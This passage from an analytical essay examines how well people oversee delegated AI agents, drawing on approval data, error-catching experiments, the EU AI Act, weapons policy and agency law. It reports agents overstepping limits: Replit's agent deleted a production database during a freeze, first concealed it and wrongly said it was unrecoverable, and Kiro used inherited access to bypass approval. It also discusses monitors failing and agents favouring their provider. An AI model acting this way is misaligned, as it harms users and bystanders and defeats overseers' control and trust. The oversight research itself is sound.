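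The most important gap for strategic decisions is that none of the incidents involved agents acting for parties with conflicting interests, as agents in bargaining normally do.

### Replit and Kiro

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose software lets people program by describing what they want. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's own site, the agent deleted a production database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that it did so during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent changes to live systems. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

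Wang and colleagues use the case as an example of insufficient control, because Lemkin had set a clear limit and the agent ignored it. Their phrase "reported itself" makes the agent sound more forthcoming than it was. Fortune writes that the agent admitted the deletion when questioned, and SaaStr writes that it first tried to conceal what it had done.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked after all. If he had believed the agent, a reversible deletion might have become permanent. According to TechTarget, Masad said the agent hadn't had access to the proper internal documents, so its statement may have been mistaken rather than deceptive. Either way, a principal shouldn't rely on the agent that caused the damage to say whether it is reversible.

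A rollback can cause losses of its own. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, it affects later edits, database changes and the context of the conversation with the AI. Someone who wants to find out what went wrong should therefore save the conversation before rolling back.

The Kiro case, described by Wang and colleagues, involved a much stronger safeguard, since changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people. In December 2025, an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, assigned the company's coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the approval rule. It decided to delete and recreate the system it was working on, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent and had no way to stop it.

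This account is less certain than that of Replit's failure, which both sides described publicly. Wang and colleagues cite an entry in an incident database and don't include Amazon's explanation. If the entry is right, the access settings are arguably as much to blame as the agent, because somebody gave the agent more access than it needed to fix a bug.

Lemkin's freeze depended on the agent's obedience. Amazon's rule didn't, but it was tied to a person's permissions, which the agent acquired. Replit's main remedy, which avoids both weaknesses, was to start separating development databases from production databases automatically, so that an agent working on a development database can't reach a production one, whatever it decides to do.

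### How often people approve and interrupt

These two cases don't show how closely people normally supervise their agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data on this from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it proceed without asking. They could also interrupt it during a *turn*, the time between starting work and stopping.

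| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent may do everything without asking | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. But the numbers could look the same if experienced users were just supervising less. Suppose new users interrupt five of every 100 turns and six go wrong, while experienced users attempt harder tasks, interrupt nine turns and have 20 go wrong. Even if every interruption hits a faulty turn, new users catch 83% of the faulty turns and experienced users catch only 45%.

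Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In Anthropic's data, only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped the agent because they already had what they needed. *SWE-chat* (2026) is a collection of real programming sessions. In the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, one of the most common problems was that the user interrupted and ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful.

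The experienced users are also an unusual group. Anthropic's comparison of approvals covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the company published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that often may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Fewer interventions can also mean that an agent needs less correction. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

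*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers over time as they repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The approval rate for these changes rose from 30.1% in each reviewer's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient overall. The reviewers also wrote about a fifth fewer comments per review as they gained experience.

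Yu and colleagues think reviewers got used to approving changes and looked less closely. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their comments most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on. If the agents' code had improved and reviewers had read it just as carefully, approvals would still have risen and comments fallen. The researchers had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that better code would make the extra approvals rational.

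Experienced users may well supervise better in one way and worse in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of programmers, suggests that people who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed read its approval requests less closely. Reading them less closely would be sensible if watching caught the errors, but none of these usage data measure how many errors it catches.

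### Planting an error

The usual worry is *automation bias*, the tendency to go along with an automated system without checking it properly. To find out whether people catch errors, researchers have to know which actions are wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research firm paid 1,053 testers to do programming work in a test environment. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the normal permission requests.

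Only 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command they were asked to review. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, software that reviews commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so using both the testers and auto mode would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

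Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default on several of its subscription plans from August 2026. The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. The company also doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the experiment, and software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The comparison may therefore overstate auto mode's advantage, but the low refusal rate is still good evidence that frequent requests for permission are a poor safeguard.

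Real users approve 97% of such requests, but this is much weaker evidence. If only one command in 100 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The same company's finding that users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval is more informative. A plan describes what the agent will do and why, which makes it easier to judge than a single command, although people may also reject a plan as a matter of taste.

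Explaining an agent's advice isn't a reliable way to prevent overreliance. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that explanations can make people rely more on an AI's recommendations without improving the joint accuracy of the person and the AI. Making people think before they accept a recommendation can reduce overreliance, but they find it less convenient. An agent selling a car could do this by asking the owner to enter the lowest price she would take before showing her the buyer's offer.

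### Regretting a job done well

People may also wish they could have stepped in even when the agent made no mistake. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages on its user's computer. The students, most of whom had little experience delegating to agents, rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5 after each task.

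The students trusted the agent least when it had to write and send an email to a professor. For this task, their trust averaged 3.10, and their wish that the agent would ask before acting averaged 4.65. Even when students rated the result as successful, they expressed regret at letting the agent do more than they would have authorised, which the researchers call *delegation regret*.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others. That may be right, but the evidence comes from a single task, the email. They also classified a task about handing in coursework as irreversible, but in that task the agent only had to find the right file and check that nothing was missing. The email task was the only one in which the agent did something to another person, so the students may have objected to any such action without a preview.

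The task instructions included sending the email, so an agent that sent it did as configured. Like the snowboard owner in Project Deal, students who expected to see the draft first may not have thought to say so.

Wheeler and colleagues found a similar wish among 289 American adults, who often wanted AI to do much of a task while they kept oversight or the final say. These are stated preferences, and the experiment with the dangerous command suggests that people who have the final say may not use it well.

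### Steering, retaliation and commitment

The ability to correct an agent also affects what other players do. Suppose the car seller can get $18,000 elsewhere, the buyer can get a similar car for $22,000, and the seller's agent can't accept less than $21,000. A buyer who knows this does best to pay $21,000, which saves him $1,000 over the similar car. But if he also knows that the seller can overrule her agent, the limit is less credible, and he can refuse and wait for her to give in.

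But if the buyer's agent has a fixed maximum of $20,000, the two agents can't agree, even though any price between $18,000 and $22,000 would have made both principals better off, so one of the principals has to be able to step in.

The same tension arises in the collective-risk dilemma. If one principal in the four-player group that ended at 78 units could have stepped in before the last round and contributed 4 units instead of 2, the group would have reached its target of 80. That principal's expected payoff would have risen from 10 to 18, and the group's from 41 to 80.

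In another group, one agent pays 1 unit per round, another pays 3 and the other two pay 2, which puts the group on course for exactly 80. After five rounds, one of the principals whose agents pay 2 gets angry with the low payer and stops contributing, so the group ends at 70. The angry principal now expects 15 instead of a certain 20, the low payer expects 15 instead of 30, and the group's total expected payoff falls from 80 to 45.

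So a rescue gains this group 39 units and retaliation loses it 35. Freedom to intervene is worth having if it saves about as many groups as it ruins. The 2025 experiment suggests that it does, since groups that played directly reached the target more often overall than groups that delegated. Retaliation is still a real danger, since people in the experiment by Brandts and Charness punished a deceitful partner twice as often when they could react on the spot. Neither collective-risk experiment let anyone interrupt an agent, so the effect of being able to stop one is unknown.

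One compromise would let principals raise, but not lower, their agents' remaining payments until the group reaches the target. They could then rescue a group that was falling short, but couldn't punish others by withholding money. But a selfish partner who knows the rule can pay less and wait for someone else to make up the difference.

### Choosing when to involve the principal

A principal can approve each step, set limits beforehand, receive alerts about exceptions or review the results between runs:

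| Control | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | A single step that is clearly wrong, before it happens | A bad result built up from acceptable steps, and anything the principal approves without reading |
| Limits set in advance | Every step that crosses the limit, however fast the agent is | Situations nobody thought of, and bad choices within the limit |
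| Alerts on exceptions | Unusual events, if there is time to react | Errors that look normal, and steps that are over in seconds |
| Review between runs | Patterns that appear only across many decisions | Irreversible harm in the run that has just ended |

Having a person approve each step is a particularly weak safeguard against gradual concessions. An agent that lowers the price of a car from $21,000 to $18,500 in steps of $100 sends 25 approval requests, none of which looks alarming. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks while customers talked it into price cuts and free goods until the business went broke. A weekly review of the accounts might have revealed the problem better than approval requests for each discount.

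Setting limits in advance is the only one of these controls that keeps up with a fast agent. The limits also preserve commitment because they work without the principal's involvement. But they have to be enforced outside the prompt, for example by marketplace software that rejects any sale below $20,000.

Alerts work only if someone responds, as Knight Capital's unread error messages showed. Wang and colleagues also include a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite 13 warnings. An agent that pauses until it gets an answer is safer, although a buyer may not wait.

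Reviewing an agent between runs allows more thought than stepping in during one. The principals who reprogrammed their agents between the two games in 2025 had this chance to reconsider. Such a review suits decisions that recur and do limited damage each time, but it can't help with a one-off decision, such as the sale of someone's only car.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends combining these controls according to risk. The agent would take low-risk actions without asking, but before a risky one it would show the user what would change and ask for approval. It would never take certain other actions. It would also save its progress so that users could undo mistakes. The car seller's agent could answer questions by itself, ask before accepting less than $20,000, and be unable to accept less than $19,000.

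Nobody has yet shown that this improves people's decisions. It should at least reduce the number of requests, so the seller is more likely to read them. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, when they had seen few requests.

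## What the evidence means for meaningful human control

People often misjudge what their agents will do, overlook errors in how they configured them and approve actions they should refuse. Whether these people are still in control depends on what control requires. If it requires choosing every action, nobody who delegates has it. Under a well-known philosophical account, however, an agent can be under human control even when its principal is not supervising it.

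### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. *Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

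The conditions adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action when the process behind it is their own and responds to reasons. A driver too drunk to steer no longer responds to reasons, but we can trace the crash to the decision to start drinking, which the driver made while still able to respond to them. Similarly, we may be able to trace a machine's action to a decision that someone made long before.

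Tracking depends on what the system would do if circumstances changed, so good behaviour on one occasion can't establish it. A broken thermostat that never stops heating may keep a house comfortable all January, but it doesn't track the owner's wish for comfort, because it would keep heating in July. By this standard, an agent with a wrong entry for a situation that never arises is still partly out of its principal's control.

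### One wrong setting

Suppose a principal in the four-player collective-risk dilemma wants her group to reach 80 units. She intends her agent to contribute 2 in the first round and to keep contributing 2 as long as the others do, but she types 0 as the opening contribution. The other three agents always contribute 2, so the account ends at 78, 2 short of the target.

The error costs the group 39 units in expectation, and her partners bear 30 of them.

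Tracking fails in the first round because she wanted the agent to pay 2 to keep the group on course, but it pays whatever the table contains. Tracking fails again in the last round, when the account holds 70 and one agent would have to pay 4 to save the group. Her agent can't respond to this because the table has no entry for the round number. Correcting the zero would have saved this group, but her agent still couldn't have made up for a similar mistake by someone else.

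Tracing probably holds. She filled in the table herself and knew that three other people would lose money if the group fell short. She didn't realise what her agent would do in the first round, but she could have found out by reading one number. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a person be able to understand the system, and she was able to. If tracing required actual understanding, it would fail for every unnoticed configuration error, and nobody would be responsible for the careless ones.

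The cautious principal in the first example of the game entered the same zero on purpose. Her agent made the same ten payments, but it did track her wish to see what the others would do before she paid. If she also wanted to reach the target, it didn't track that wish. Whether an agent satisfies tracking therefore depends on which of a principal's reasons count, and perhaps on whether her partners' reasons count too.

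A language-model agent can fail both conditions. A principal could hardly foresee the bias that made Llama 3.1 70B prefer whichever action was called A. The model's developer could have discovered the bias but knew nothing about the principal's game or who would lose money in it. Each therefore has only part of the understanding that tracing requires.

### Is careful configuration enough?

If control consists of tracking and tracing, a principal who configures her agent well may need to do nothing more, because neither condition requires anyone to watch the agent work. She also keeps the advantages of commitment and doesn't have to rely on last-minute approval, which was a poor safeguard in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

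Relying on people to specify their goals carefully is a weak point in human control. Many delegating groups missed their target in the 2025 experiment, and about half of the reward functions that Booth and colleagues collected from experts failed in the hardest layouts. The people in both studies had time to think and a reason to do well.

A defender of meaningful human control can answer that people needed better tools, such as exhaustive checks and well-chosen test cases. This answer is good for simple agents but much weaker for language models.

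Better tools also can't help with reasons that arise only after a person has instructed an agent. Suppose a woman tells her agent on Monday to hold out all week for a high price for her car. On Wednesday, her employer offers her a job abroad that starts on Friday, and a quick sale now matters more to her than another $1,000. The agent still holds out for a high price. No test she could have run on Monday would have revealed the problem, because her instructions matched what she wanted then.

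Configuration alone is therefore most convincing as a form of control when the agent acts briefly and the rules are known. The collective-risk dilemma meets both conditions, and people still found it difficult to configure their agents.

### The power to step in

The example of the car seller's new job is the best argument for requiring that a principal be able to intervene. A principal can make the agent respond to what she has learned since instructing it only if she can still change its instructions. Agency law, which covers people who act for others, has a similar requirement. In the definition Riedl and Desai quote, the agent acts on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control".

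*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes two ways of stepping in, which are revoking an agent's mandate, so that it no longer has authority to act for the principal, and shutting the agent down. A customer may hold the mandate while the company that runs the software has the power to shut it down.

The car seller needs to both revoke the agent's mandate and shut the agent down. If she revokes the mandate but the agent keeps writing to buyers, a buyer may reasonably believe that it still speaks for her, and the legal doctrine of *apparent authority* may then bind her to the deal. If she shuts the agent down without telling anyone, its outstanding offers may remain open.

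However, the power to intervene gives no control if nobody can use it in time, and a buyer's agent may accept an offer before the seller has read it. Those who insist on intervention can reply that this is a reason to slow the agent down or not to delegate the decision at all. That reply is consistent, but in a fast market the seller who waits may lose the buyer.

Intervention can also make the outcome worse. If a principal gets angry midway through a collective-risk game and intervenes to stop her agent from contributing, the agent tracks her current reasons, but the calmer reasons she had when she configured it may have been better.

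Requiring that people be able to intervene makes sense when harm builds up slowly enough for them to do so, as with a week of bad discounts. When an agent can do irreversible harm within seconds, supporters of the requirement should acknowledge that it is in effect an argument against using the agent without other safeguards.

### When a duty to oversee makes matters worse

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies that prescribe it and found that they rely on people to do things they mostly can't do, according to the research. The policies then help legitimise flawed and controversial systems, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch the errors. They also let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

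In Anthropic's experiment, adding the human testers to the automatic reviewer would have blocked hardly any more of the planted commands. A company that used both could truthfully say that a person had approved every command its agents ran, and its customers might think the approval made the system much safer.

A lot of evidence supports Green's claim that people oversee systems badly. Green also claims that oversight duties lead agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. This is harder to establish, because it requires knowing what the agencies would have done without the duty. Some might have bought the same system and had nobody check it. A duty can also force manufacturers to build in logs and a means of stopping the system, which are useful even if the person assigned to use them is often distracted.

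Green's remedy is persuasive even if one doubts the second claim. He wants agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate, and to support any proposed human oversight with evidence that it works. The public should be able to review this justification before the agency adopts the system.

An agency could collect part of that evidence quite cheaply by planting errors among the decisions that an overseer reviews. If she caught all of 29 randomly chosen errors, the agency could be 95% confident that she would catch more than 90% of errors of that kind, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The test wouldn't show how she would deal with errors that nobody had thought to plant, but an overseer who missed most of the planted ones would be a poor safeguard.

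### Blame without control

If oversight doesn't work, the overseer may still get the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone* in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

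One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. Much of the public blame fell on them. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them when they most needed that practice.

A principal is in a crumple zone when she is blamed for something she couldn't have prevented, not whenever her agent does something she didn't want. The woman who typed a zero into her table could have prevented the near miss, so it is fair to hold her responsible. The principal whose agent preferred actions called A couldn't have prevented what it did, and blaming her for a bad prompt would protect the developer. An employee who must approve hundreds of requests a day falls between these cases, because she could have read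 the harmful request but nobody could have read all of them carefully.

Elish's cases show that people misplace blame in this way, but not how often. Sometimes the blame falls elsewhere. After Knight Capital's losses, the SEC took action against the company, not the technician who had failed to copy the new code. When mixed groups failed in the 2022 collective-risk experiment, most people unfairly blamed the agents for contributing less.

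### Google DeepMind's proposals for delegation

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a way to keep authority and responsibility together when people and AI agents delegate tasks to one another. They argue that existing systems mostly divide tasks by simple rules and adapt poorly when something goes wrong. In their framework, whoever delegates a task also transfers authority and accountability, makes the intention and limits clear, and has some way to establish trust in the recipient.

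The amount of oversight would depend on the task. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, is irreversible, so it calls for stricter limits on the agent's authority. A mathematical proof is easy to verify, so the principal needs little trust in whoever produced it. Open-ended research is hard to verify and requires either a very trustworthy agent or intensive supervision. Fixed checks may be enough in stable conditions, but in uncertain ones the agent should be able to call on a person when a problem arises.

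The proposals also cover agents that pass tasks on to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *zone of indifference* from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. A language model usually complies with any request that doesn't trigger its safety training, so small misunderstandings can pass through many agents in a long chain. If each transfer had a 95% chance of preserving the principal's intention (an invented figure), five transfers would preserve it only 77% of the time.

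Under their solution, *dynamic cognitive friction*, an agent should notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in context, then question it or ask a person. This would address the main weakness of prompts, which is that the model silently fills in whatever the principal left out.

It is much less clear that current models can do this. Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn that models may be reluctant to challenge a request because they tend to flatter users and follow instructions. An agent also has to recognise that it is missing information. In Project Deal, an agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already had. To avoid this, it would have had to think of asking what he owned.

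Asking a person works only if that person has time to answer. Tomašev and colleagues use the term *span of control* for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, and want to know the equivalent number for agents. A simple calculation shows why the limit can be lower than it looks. Suppose each agent sends an alert every ten minutes on average, at random times, and the overseer needs 65 seconds to deal with each one. If alerts keep her busy for a share ρ of her time, a new alert waits on average

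65ρ / (2(1 − ρ)) seconds

before she gets to it. With five agents, ρ is 0.54 and the average wait is 38 seconds. With nine agents, she could in principle still handle every alert, but ρ is 0.975 and the average wait is 21 minutes. If deals become binding after two minutes, she can supervise five agents tolerably well, and nine hardly at all. The calculation also assumes that she never gets tired or makes mistakes.

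### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. "High-risk" covers systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and some systems built into regulated products. An agent that sells someone's used car would normally not be high-risk, but one that decides on employees' promotions could be.

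As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to do five things, and the experiments on delegation bear on each of them:

| What overseers must be able to do | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Vafa and colleagues found that people expected models to succeed on many questions the models got wrong |
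| Remain aware of automation bias | Being aware of the bias may not prevent it, and nearly all of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command |
| Interpret the output correctly | Siu and colleagues' participants judged 45% of the rule sets correctly |
| Decide not to use the system, or override it | Zhu and colleagues' participants often overrode good advice and earned less as a result |
| Interrupt it with a stop button or something similar | A director at Meta couldn't stop her agent from her phone while it deleted her emails |

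None of these studies tested an overseer under the Act, and some of the tasks were quite different from checking a high-risk system. A bank employee who has reviewed credit decisions for years may do much better than a stranger reading logical formulas. The Act accounts for this difference by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

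The law presumes that design and training can produce a capable overseer, but the evidence for this is mixed. Prasad and colleagues' tool helped people choose the right rule by showing them concrete cases, which supports the emphasis on design. Training has less support so far, since practice made no clear difference in a small experiment by Hurley and colleagues.

For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately. A second reviewer helps, but not by much if both reviewers miss most errors. If each caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, and they worked independently, together they would catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. They might catch fewer if each relied on the other to look closely.

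Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch. A provider could therefore supply clear instructions and a working stop button without anyone knowing whether the oversight is effective. Tests with planted errors would measure effectiveness as the share of those errors the overseer catches.

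There is time to develop such tests. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for systems built into regulated products. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

### Weapons configured before use

Autonomous weapons raise the same problem with much higher stakes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its 2021 position that once a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a *target profile*, a general description of what to attack. The profile might specify a shape, a heat signature or a radar signal. The person may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when.

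The effect of a profile depends on where someone uses it. Suppose a profile matches 95% of tanks and 1% of tractors. In an area with 20 tanks and 100 tractors, it matches about 19 tanks and one tractor. In farmland with 20 tanks and 2,000 tractors, it matches about 19 tanks and 20 tractors. A test in the first area would have given little warning of how many tractors the profile would match in the second.

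An enemy can exploit a weapon's target profile, for instance by building decoys or hiding tanks among tractors. Launching the weapon is therefore a strategic decision, and it can lead to an unforeseen interaction even when the weapon works as its users configured it.

Diplomats have discussed rules for these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. A group of government experts will instead have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), and a binding protocol is still possible.

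WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules. The conference decides by consensus, so any member can prevent an agreement. Activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language.

The ICRC wants a binding agreement that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. A commander using a permitted weapon would need to predict what a profile will do in a particular place. In the closest experiment on configured agents, a capture-the-flag study by Siu and colleagues, participants usually missed the faulty rules. Trained officers might do better than those beginners, but they would face a moving enemy.

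The proposed ban has an advantage over a general duty of oversight because it keeps people from using a weapon when they can't predict what it will do. A duty of oversight could let them use it and then make the overseer responsible for the result.

### The American directive

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 edition. It aims to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike.

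According to the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*, the 2012 edition defined an unintended engagement, in part, as damage to people or objects that the operators "did not intend to be the targets". To apply that definition, investigators need to know what the operators intended. They can't work this out from a record of the target profile, because the profile may contain the error. As in the collective-risk experiments, someone would have to write down the intention separately, before the weapon is used.

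The directive also requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to a provisional summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. They can do so only if someone is watching, can recognise the problem and has time to act.

These requirements may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The memorandum defines *controllability* as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results "and take corrective action as needed". This definition covers intervention but sets no standard for how quickly people must be able to act or how reliably they must notice errors.

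The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. This keeps the power to stop the system within the chain of command. It also means a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can't switch the system off itself and has to persuade the military to act.

American targeting doctrine may increase reliance on monitoring. A revision approved in April envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. At present, a person initiates the action. In response to the report, a Pentagon official said that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

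Under current practice, nothing happens if the person is distracted, but an action initiated by the machine goes ahead unless somebody notices a problem and stops it. The experiments give little reason to think people monitor well enough to catch such problems. Soldiers train for their work and know that lives depend on it, so they may be more attentive than paid software testers, but they may also have less time.

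It isn't certain that anyone will monitor a military AI system once it is deployed. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each from a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten projects were among more than 300, not all of them weapons, and some were at an early stage. The office that helps teach staff about the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions.

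### Agency law and the loyal interpreter

Agency law relies less on the principal's foresight and more on the agent's judgement. Riedl and Desai give the example of someone who asks an agent to send a document by overnight mail but doesn't say which company to use. The agent has *implied authority* to do whatever he reasonably understands the task to require, so he may choose the company. If the principal allows him up to $100 and he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

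He also owes the principal a *duty of loyalty*, which means he must act for her benefit instead of his own. If she sends him to buy goods for $10,000 and he finds them for $9,000, he can't keep the difference. Because of this duty, she doesn't have to list everything he must not do.

The law therefore assumes an agent who can work out what an incomplete instruction means and has reasons to follow it loyally. People have this ability only to a degree. In the tax experiment by Köbis and colleagues, human agents were about as inconsistent as language models when the instructions called for partial cheating, although they often refused to cheat fully, which suggests that they used some judgement of their own.

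The car-bargaining experiment by Imas and colleagues gives some indication of whether language models can fill gaps in their instructions as a good broker would. The results depended heavily on who had written the prompts. If the agents had filled the gaps well, a weak prompt would have cost its author little.

Penalties don't work the same way either. A software agent that overspends by $50 has no money of its own, so its principal or the company behind it has to bear the loss. Riedl and Desai mention an airline's chatbot that offered a customer a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline, Air Canada, to compensate him. The ruling seems right, because the airline had chosen to use the chatbot and could check what it told people far more easily than the customer could.

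Agency law also protects the people an agent deals with by encouraging the agent to disclose whom it represents. Riedl and Desai argue that designers of shopping agents have neglected this. Disclosure would also help with tracing, because a buyer who receives a faulty car from an anonymous agent may not know whom to hold responsible.

Their other concern is that an agent may be loyal to the company that provides it. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a product for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys the more expensive one because the provider has a deal with that seller. The agent has stayed within its instructions, and the user is probably satisfied because she paid less than her limit.

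A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty, but the principal could complain only if she found out. The employees in Project Deal rated the deals made by weaker and stronger agents as almost equally fair, and those agents weren't trying to hide anything. A user who never sees the $425 offer is even less likely to notice.
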